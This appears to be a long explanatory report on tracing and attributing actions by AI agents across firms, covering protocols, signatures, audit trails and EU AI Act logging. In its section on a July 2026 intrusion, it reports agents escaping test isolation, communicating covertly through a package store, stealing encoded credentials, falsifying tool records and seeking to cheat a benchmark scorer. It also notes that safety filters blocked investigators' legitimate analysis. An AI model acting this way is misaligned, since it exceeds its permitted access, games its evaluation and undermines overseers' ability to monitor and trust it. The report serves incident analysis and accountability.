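| Trace context | Optional, with reserved field names | Recommended, in web headers |
| Sender's identity | Name and version recommended but unverified; authorization recommended over the web | The server must authenticate every request under its declared scheme |
| Signatures | None required on messages | Optional, on the agent's public description |
| Shared identifiers | Request number | Task and message identifiers, optional conversation identifier |

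MCP reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in each request's metadata. Baggage is a separate W3C format for other details that travel with a request. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind this rule, libraries might otherwise choose different names for the same field and break traces. Support still depends on the library. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains that the Ruby library passes the three values through unchanged but leaves developers to connect them to a tracing tool. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of the Python library passes on trace context automatically, while servers that use version 1 need patches to the library's internal code.

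The July revision also removes a way to match the two sides of an MCP call when trace context is lost. Investigators could previously match them by session identifier and request number, but the protocol no longer has sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The request number is not enough on its own, because it has to differ only from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client could use the same number thousands of times in a day. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues its own reference, such as a basket number, which the client returns as a tool argument. That reference would be ideal for matching records, but traces leave out tool arguments by default.

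Retries create another ambiguity. If the connection breaks before a response arrives, the client has to resend the request under a new number. Resending a price lookup is harmless, but if the buying agent had ordered through an MCP tool, the supplier might have booked the first request before the connection broke. The two request numbers would not show whether the buyer wanted one order or two.

The revision makes some records easier to keep. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), web requests must now state the method and tool name in headers, and servers reject a request if its headers disagree with its body. A gateway between two firms can therefore log which tool a client called without reading the body. But MCP is phasing out the feature that let a server send log messages to its client, and recommends OpenTelemetry as one replacement. OpenTelemetry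 data normally goes to whoever runs the server, so the client may end up with fewer records of the server's work.

A2A is designed to let agents from different firms work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools, so the buyer's trace stops at the supplier's agent. The buyer can still ask that agent for a task's current state, results and recent messages, but the supplier may return fewer messages than requested. Saving this information while the task runs is worthwhile because the supplier controls the copy available later.

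Tracing in A2A depends on both sides following recommendations. An earlier A2A guide recommends that they pass on W3C headers and log task identifiers, and Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* repeats this advice. An extension from Aion standardizes the headers but sends trace context only from the caller to the receiver. It relies on servers matching their data in shared stores, which a firm and its supplier seldom have.

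A2A puts credentials in the HTTP headers and no identity information in the messages, so a saved copy of the message text doesn't show who sent it. The supplier also has to record which credential it accepted. If all of the buyer's agents share one credential, that record identifies the buyer but not the agent that sent the message.

The optional signature covers the Agent Card, a public file that describes an agent and how to reach it. *Card Signing*, from another agent framework, AG2, notes that signing a card and checking the signature are separate choices, so a supplier may sign a card whose signature no customer checks. Even a valid signature proves only who published the card and doesn't cover the orders the agent later accepts.

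### Fifty units or five hundred

In another version of the purchase, the buyer's log contains a purchase request for 50 units, an instruction to order 50 and a record of sending an order for 50. The supplier's log contains a received order for 500, a stock check for 500 and an invoice for 500. Both logs could be hash chains that pass every check.

Several explanations remain. The buying agent's software may have sent 500 while logging 50, or software between the firms may have changed the number. The supplier's agent may have misread the order. Either firm may also have written a false log from the start.

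The buyer can sign each order with its private key. The signature should cover the quantity, the item, the supplier's name and the buyer's order number. It should also cover a number that the buyer never reuses, so that nobody can submit the same order twice. The supplier can reply with a signed receipt that repeats the quantity and contains a hash of the signed order. Each firm keeps both documents.

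| What the firms can produce | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two unsigned logs | That the records conflict | Almost everything else |
| Buyer's signature on 500 | The buyer's key signed an order for 500 | Which agent or person caused it, and whether someone stole the key |
| Buyer's signature on 50, no receipt | The buyer's key signed an order for 50 | Whether the supplier received it, and whether the buyer also sent one for 500 |
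| Buyer's signature on 50, supplier's receipt for 50 | The supplier's system acknowledged an order for 50 | Why it booked 500, and whether another order followed |
| Buyer's signature on 50, supplier's receipt for 500 | The supplier's reply contained the wrong quantity | Why the supplier changed it, and why the buyer didn't notice |

Besides preserving evidence, the receipt lets the buyer's software compare the quantity in the receipt with the quantity in the order and, if they differ, stop the purchase before anything ships.

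The two firms may still disagree about what a correctly signed order means. If the supplier sells bolts in packs of ten, the buyer may have meant 50 single bolts while the supplier's agent read "50 units" as 50 packs, or 500 bolts. The signatures prove that both firms had the same text, which narrows the dispute to the catalogue and the contract. The buyer needs its own internal records to find out whether the mistake began with the planner or the buying agent, because the signatures can't show this.

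The receipt also puts the firm that signs first at a disadvantage. The supplier could withhold its receipt for a signed order until it knows whether the price has moved in its favour. The firms can agree that an order without a receipt expires after a minute, or send both documents through a third party. The expiry rule is cheaper, but the firms would still have to agree on whether the receipt arrived in time.

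### Identifiers for agents and records of authority

A signature links a message to a key, but someone still has to link the key to an agent and a responsible person. Several proposals aim to do this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could show the supplier only that it is dealing with an AI agent, or it could also identify the agent and the organization behind it. Activity logs could range from basic details to full inputs and outputs.

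*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, as well as the general product. If the buying firm runs 40 copies of its buying agent, an investigator can't tell from the product name which copy placed the order. According to the paper, such identifiers are most useful where agents make financial transactions or contact people, which would include this purchase.

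*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiers as one part of a larger set of shared systems outside the agents. Some of these systems would link an agent's actions to a user or company, while others would report incidents or undo harmful actions. A working way to cancel the wrong order might help the buyer more than a complete record of how the mistake happened.

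An identifier doesn't show what an agent was allowed to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. One credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third records which powers the user delegated to the agent. The paper also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit.

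In the purchase, the delegation credential might permit orders of up to 100 units. A supplier's agent that checked it would refuse an order for 500. If the supplier booked the order anyway, the credential would be evidence that the supplier could have known the order was too large. But if the limit were 1,000, the credential would permit both 50 and 500, so it would not help to show which quantity the buyer wanted.

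Records of who authorized an agent's actions can also have gaps. When an A2A agent needs permission during a task, it marks the task as awaiting authorization and normally has to explain what it needs. The credential should arrive through a separate secure channel, so the task's history may show what the agent asked for but not who approved it, unless the firm also saves the approval.

### Privacy, surveillance and commercial secrets

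If every website and supplier records the same identifier for an agent, they could combine a person's purchases, searches and medical appointments into one profile. *Visibility into AI Agents* acknowledges this risk, as well as the power that central monitoring could give to a government or a few large companies. One way to limit profiling is to give an agent a different identifier for each organization, and to keep the link to a real person with a party that reveals it only for a legitimate investigation. This protects people from ordinary suppliers but not from the party holding the links, so it works only if the law restricts that party too.

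Tracing tools could create the same problem by accident. W3C prohibits personal information in `traceparent` and `tracestate`. *Observability*, from the Kubernetes project for managing software across many computers, proposes using baggage instead to pass along an identifier for the user who delegated authority to an agent. Inside one company, that would help an investigator find out who started a task. But if nobody removed the baggage before the message left the company, the supplier would receive the identifier too.

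Companies also have secrets to protect from each other. The buyer doesn't want its supplier to read the planner's instructions, which may include the highest price it would accept. The supplier doesn't want to reveal its stock or its terms for other customers. But most disputes don't require either firm to open its whole trace. A signed order and receipt contain only what the firms already told each other, and a Merkle proof can reveal one log entry without exposing the others. This is enough to show whether the quantity changed between the firms. To find out why the supplier's agent changed it, someone, perhaps a neutral expert who reports only the conclusion, would have to see the supplier's internal records.

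### NIST's project on agent identity

Standards bodies have only begun to deal with these questions. On February 5, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by April 2 on its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). NIST asked how organizations use agents and which standards they follow. It also asked about auditing and non-repudiation, which means being able to prove that a party took an action it later denies.

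*Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the planned result of the NIST project as a practical guide based on laboratory demonstrations with commercially available products. Such a guide would help firms apply existing methods, but a buyer could not enforce it against its supplier. According to NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis.

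W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) lists Level 2 of Trace Context among the standards the group plans to deliver. Level 2 adds a flag showing that part of the trace identifier is random, which helps with consistent sampling but doesn't prove who sent a message.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

US securities markets already have a record that follows orders across thousands of firms. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects reports from brokers and exchanges on orders for shares and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required it in 2012 under Rule 613. Before the rule, regulators had needed almost five months to publish their reconstruction of May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

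The CAT doesn't require every firm to use the same order number. Each firm keeps its own, and the central system links the firms one step at a time:

1. The first broker gives the order an identifier for this transfer and sends it to the second broker.
2. The first broker reports that it sent the order, and the second reports that it accepted it. Both reports include the transfer identifier.
3. The central system matches the reports using that identifier, the date, the security and the names of the two firms.
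4. If the second broker sends the order on, it creates a new transfer identifier and the process repeats.

Firms normally report by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. If a report has no match, the firm receives an error and has until 8 a.m. on the third trading day after the event to correct it. The CAT therefore finds many missing records while both firms can still supply them.

Brokers must keep the clocks they use for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of NIST's time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for automated traders to place many orders. If two brokers' timestamps are closer together than that, they can't establish which broker acted first, but a record linking the order one broker sent to the order the other accepted can.

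When the SEC approved the plan for this system in 2016, it estimated that the whole industry would spend $2.4 billion to set it up and $1.7 billion a year after that. The central system later cost far more to run than its planners had expected, and its initial budget for 2025 was about $250 million. Brokers and exchanges fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement, in part because the SEC had not adequately explained why exchanges could pass all of their share on to brokers.

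Critics also object to the government collecting records of every investor's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing, and a 2024 lawsuit called the CAT unconstitutional surveillance. Supporters reply that regulators can't trace manipulation across firms if each firm holds only its own part of the record. The SEC replaced social security numbers with coded identifiers in 2020, and in February 2025 it exempted brokers from reporting individual customers' names, addresses and birth years. Regulators can still use the code to follow one customer's orders across brokers, and they can ask a broker for the customer's name.

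The bolt-buying firm and its supplier could adopt the linking rule without building anything like the CAT. Their contract could require both to log the buyer's order number with every message and compare quantities once a day. An order for bolts, like an order for shares, has only a few fields to compare. A long negotiation between two agents would be harder to check this way, because the firms would first have to agree which sentence counted as the order.

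## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed from two sets of records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike securities brokers, who know in advance whose reports they have to match, neither company knew for a week that the other held the rest of the evidence.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company ran the test in isolated environments, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store, which ran on Artifactory. Some of them used the store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and on July 11 they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

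| Date | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | | Responders find agents using the package store as a message board |
| July 5 | | After an outage, responders find unauthorized administrator access and take the store offline |
| July 11–13 | Agents are inside production systems until Hugging Face cuts their access | The tests continue |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | |
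| July 17 | | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19 | | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| July 20 | Hugging Face confirms that the evidence matches | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files |

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model the attacker had used, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight.

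On July 27 Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had taken over a code sandbox that belonged to neither company and used it as a base. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox and matched them with logs from its own platform. The resulting record contains about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

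The sandbox logs were valuable because they began before the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts the agents' actions by day, with 4,914 on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But Hugging Face recovered only part of these logs, as much by luck as by design, so the agents may have taken actions that are missing from the total.

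The records were also hard to read. Fortune reports that most of the actions failed, so the few that mattered were mixed in with thousands that achieved nothing. Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings during the attack, but according to noze, nothing combined them into a serious enough alert. A plain search of the logs later found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the encoding.

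Hugging Face used language models for much of this work. It first tried models through commercial services, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests to analyse the attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

The reconstruction had two weaknesses for attribution. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", although hundreds of agents took part. The reconstruction was also based on commands and their effects, so Hugging Face had to infer what the agents were trying to achieve.

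### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked, including transcripts of its agents' runs, their reasoning text and the messages they left in the package store. But until early July, many of its research workloads used the same credential for that store. OpenAI does not say whether this made agents hard to tell apart. In principle, a shared credential would do so, as with the bolt buyer's agents, and an investigator would need other evidence to identify the agent, such as a transcript containing the same request.

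OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6 as a security measure. The change improves attribution only if each workload gets its own credential, and OpenAI does not say whether it does.

Some OpenAI staff already knew that agents were communicating. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert that something was scanning the research network, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

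The July 5 alert followed an outage of the store. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, so they took the store offline and kept a copy of its contents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or what the communication meant. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents had built a new message board by the next day.

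Evidence that the agents were communicating therefore existed before the intrusion, but it did not reach the people who could have acted on it. Part of the reason may be that the alerts concerned a network scan and a failed server, which are familiar security problems that a team can fix without asking why separate agents were writing to each other.

OpenAI now has software that monitors its agents' reasoning, and it claims this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after learning what had happened, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the software would catch a different kind of incident.

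### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Two days later, activity inside OpenAI's systems that was not part of the intrusion triggered the alert that led the company to discover what had happened. Responders investigating the alert found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

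On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. Simon Willison, who built a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, notes that this is how OpenAI learned its agents were responsible. Hugging Face added that two other items from OpenAI's investigation had also appeared in its own investigation.

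| Found in both investigations | What it suggested | Why it was not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents held what Hugging Face's intruder had taken | Two intruders can steal the same credential |
| The network name of OpenAI's package store | The intruder had some connection to OpenAI | OpenAI might have been another victim |
| The account on the storage service | Both sets of activity used the same storage place | The account's password or key had leaked publicly, so anyone could have used it |

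Together, the three matches were strong evidence, and OpenAI could then check its agents' transcripts. The two companies' records shared no trace identifier. The stolen credentials linked them instead, as an order number links the bolt buyer's records to its supplier's, although nobody had put the credentials there for that purpose.

The two accounts still differ on when some events happened. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows agents running commands with full control of the outside sandbox from 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's list of events puts the first command on what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30, and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. Inaccurate clocks are unlikely to explain a gap of several hours. Each company probably listed the earliest event its own records could confirm, in which case OpenAI's records lacked the earlier events.

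### Corrections to the timeline

Hugging Face changed its account several times after publishing it. Dubach lists the corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and some of them can be seen by comparing quotations of the account. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes what seems to be the earlier text, while Schneier quotes the later one.

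| Subject | Earlier account | Corrected account |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | One figure that did not separate the campaign from the intrusion | About four and a half days in all, of which two and a half were inside Hugging Face |
| The outside sandbox | On a third-party provider's infrastructure | A customer of that provider was hosting it |
| The five customer datasets that agents opened | They held solutions to the test | Their names and files suggest a connection to the test |

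The July 30 correction mattered most for attribution. An unknown party had set up the sandbox on Modal, a cloud computing service, and labelled it CyberGym, the name of another security benchmark. According to Dubach, the sandbox had an entry point that the original CyberGym lacks. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. The correction also made clear that the ExploitGym team had no part in running OpenAI's test.

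A name in a log may only be a label that someone chose, and it does not show who operated the system. A reader of the raw logs could easily have blamed any of these parties, because all their names appeared in them. In the bolt buyer's case, the sender name "supplier-orders" would likewise not show who operated the system that sent the message.

Dubach argues that such corrections are not a failure, but that silently changing the claims would be. That seems right, though corrections do not reach every copy of a claim. For example, noze's summary describes the five datasets as holding solutions.

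### What the transcripts added

The most detailed account of the agents is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

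Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. The message board copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the step in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. But most transcripts were missing a small part of the run, so the collection covered only a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board. The copy of the board also didn't include some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

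The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. They consider their method reasonably well tested but warn that the estimates may be slightly wrong. Such errors hardly affect a graph of messages per hour, but they could make it unclear which of two agents acted first.

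The records may also have changed before anyone copied them. By July 13, agents had gained administrator rights over the package store that held the message board, and OpenAI says it made its copy on July 20. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but found no successful attempt, and they think the copy is unlikely to differ from the original in any important way. A tamper-evident log could have given them stronger evidence of whether messages had been changed.

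They found falsified tool records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, and as far as they could tell, the falsifications were all small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its automated graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if those systems read a different copy of the records, but neither report establishes whether they did.

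### Relying on a model to read the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The team used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues say that using agents to read the records made them less confident in their findings. The reading agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The report may therefore be too charitable about the attackers' motives or exaggerate how well they coordinated. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had.

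The investigators also first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of some project. They learned only on their third visit that it usually referred to a particular agent. That agent was one of the main coordinators and had sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods.

Even so, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without AI models, and Hugging Face says much the same about its own investigation. Checking samples, as the investigators did with the 100 messages, works less well for an explanation of why hundreds of agents acted as they did, because a short extract makes little sense without the messages around it.

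### Who decides what investigators can see

Wijk and colleagues believe that their work sets an "excellent precedent" for independent investigations. OpenAI let outsiders into a live investigation, answered their questions and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it gave them a much broader set of transcripts, which led them to revise and expand their report.

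The obvious objections are that six days is very little time to investigate an incident of this size, and that OpenAI set the limits. OpenAI restricted the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the incident. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

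They also acknowledge a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage the next company from inviting outside investigators. They say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

The objection about scope is more serious. More time partly solved the first problem, since each visit improved the evidence. But the agreement did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so even with more time they could not have examined why the June 27 warning led to nothing, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that.

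Outsiders have also studied the case without OpenAI's permission. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a security vendor, describes 510 files that the vendor recovered from two public repositories where agents had stored their work. The files cover less than nine hours of a roughly 108-hour campaign. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which researchers from several organizations published on September 25, also relies on public traces and reports many previously unknown behaviours. Such work is a useful check on both companies, but it can cover only what the agents left in public.

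### The delay before the other side knows

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion and saved the evidence, so the delay mainly affected how soon it could identify the source.

In another case, notification of the June 18 access to an Australian Medicare portal came only on September 10, 84 days later. An organization that keeps its access logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant entries by then, unless it had noticed the access on its own. Legal reporting deadlines, such as those in the EU AI Act, can shorten such delays only once the company running the agents knows what they did.

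### Which attributions the records support

| Question | Best answer | How well the records support it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents were they? | OpenAI's | Very well, since both companies' records and the agents' own transcripts agree |
| Which models? | An internal research model for about 95 percent of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest | Well, though Wijk and colleagues can't rule out a few agents that used other models |
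| Did agents change Hugging Face's published software? | No | Fairly well, but it rests on Hugging Face's own review |
| What were the agents looking for? | Ways to cheat on the test | Well for cheating in general, less well for the particular aim |
| Which agent caused the intrusion? | No single one | Poorly |

The third answer needs careful wording because the agents did change something. OpenAI reports that they modified a private code repository and proposed a change, but failed to get it into any released product. According to Dubach, Hugging Face found that no unauthorized change shipped.

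The reports disagree about the agents' aim. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. This explanation is better supported because it draws on messages between the agents as well as on reasoning text, which can leave out what drove a choice. Hugging Face could not have reached this explanation from a list of commands.

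Identifying one responsible agent is difficult for the same reason as identifying one decisive step. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them, and the next day it was the first to obtain internal data. Another agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to a single instance of its internal model. But other agents were also searching for credentials, and several repeated the first successful methods in separate runs. If the first agent had stopped, another might well have done the same a few hours later, so the counterfactual test may not identify any agent as responsible.

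The test was probably part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task had a strong reason to look for a way around it. But they may also have joined the board because they worked for longer. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the longer it let them work, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early. Rerunning the same agents with only solvable tasks could help separate the two effects, but OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model on July 25, and Wijk and colleagues were never able to query it.

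## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

OpenAI chose which records of the Hugging Face intrusion to let outside investigators read. For some AI systems, the European Union's AI Act will require certain records and let authorities demand them.

The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk systems. Most of these are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and judging whether a person can repay a loan. The rest are products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or safety components of products, that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Buying bolts is on neither list, so these duties don't require the bolt-buying firm or its supplier to keep any logs.

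A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, and one firm can be both provider and deployer.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can record events automatically |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
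| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 72 | Provider | Monitor the system's performance after sale |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them |

### Three purposes and one list of fields

The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the provision, is less than a page long. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The second requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system" and names three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

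- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The third paragraph lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

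The Act gives no such list for any other kind of system. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that it therefore sets no minimum log content for credit scoring. The three purposes also don't require a record of what each component did, so a provider could log enough for all three and still not know which tool call or model step determined a decision. Mahale also searched the Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for the words "agent", "multi-agent" and "orchestration", and found none of them.

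### Who keeps the logs

A provider must keep the logs its system generates "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty, so a provider and a deployer may both have to keep logs of the same system, according to the data-protection site datenschutz notizen. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

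Authorities can demand logs under Article 21, but only those the provider controls. The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, while the minimum for logs is six months. Mahale notes that a general description of a system can therefore remain available long after the record of what it did on a particular day is gone.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data on how its system performs after sale, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027.

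Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until they have informed the authorities. If a false memory note had caused an incident, a firm that corrected the note before informing them might breach this rule. Saving a copy of the note first would be sensible, but Article 73 doesn't specify which records the investigation should use.

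The European Commission's consultation notice *AI Act* (2025) introduced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission does not seem to have published it.

### Dates after the 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the supporting standards are late. A system already in use before the date for its category generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

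The postponement did not cover Article 73, which requires providers to investigate incidents. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the article's start date, and Mahale treats the duty to investigate as already in force. On that reading, providers may have to explain an incident during a 16-month period when the Act does not yet require them to keep logs.

However, the reporting duty may have no practical effect yet, because the amendment also postponed the section of the Act that determines which systems are high-risk. A provider could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has to file a report about one before then.

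### Common overstatements

Article 12 does not name most of the log fields that guides to the Act often present as legal requirements. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for finding compliance gaps, treats a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and risk flags as "mandatory fields". Prediction Guard, which sells AI software, adds the model version, data version and "decision logic". Most of these fields would help an investigator, but the only ones Article 12 names are some inputs and the people who verified the results, and it requires these only in logs of remote biometric identification.

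| Claim | What the text requires |
|---|---|
| Logs must be immutable | Article 12 does not mention protection against changes |
| Logs must contain full prompts and answers | The logs must serve three purposes, and only remote biometric identification has minimum fields |
| Firms must keep logs for the system's lifetime | The system must be able to record throughout its lifetime, but the minimum retention period is six months |
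| Every AI agent needs logs | Only high-risk systems do |

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), written by someone building a tool that signs log entries, is more careful about immutability. It acknowledges that Article 12 does not use the term "tamper-proof". But it also claims that a tool will satisfy the aim of Article 12 if it keeps signing keys away from the agent, signs every action and chains the signatures. This goes too far, because signing does not make a log complete.

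Even careful readers can mistakenly apply Article 12's biometric list to other systems. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, partly to comply with Article 12. According to the study, a gap remains because the logs identify the customer organization but not the person who checked a result. Article 12 requires logs to identify that person only if the product does remote biometric identification, although recording the name could still help show that a person had supervised the system.

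Although the Act prescribes few fields, logs must still help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. A credit-scoring system that recorded only when it started and stopped would hardly do either. Article 12 doesn't forbid sampling, but a system that randomly discards the logs of nine in ten runs may also discard the events it must be able to record.

### The logging standards

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. However, the Commission's request for a logging standard gives little direction. Mahale found that its whole specification is 32 words long and requires the standard to cover the elements of Article 12, which itself lacks the needed detail.

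Two draft standards are close to completion. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on how to log AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that connects this technical work to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the division is deliberate and avoids developing the same material twice. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), the international draft entered its final approval stage on August 28, 2026, and the European draft was under approval in late September.

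The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Commission had published a reference to only one standard under the Act. That standard covers providers' quality management, not logging.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes a December 2025 draft of the international standard. The draft called for logging during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Entries were to include times, component identifiers, error details, retries and, where privacy allowed, user identifiers. Component identifiers would help show which agent caused a failure, and a record of retries could show whether an agent had placed the same order twice. But much of the required content described errors, and an agent can pass on a wrong value without raising an error. The draft also let each developer choose the log format.

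The public sample of CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a lower standard than attribution, because a system of several agents could meet it even if nobody could tell which agent misread a document.

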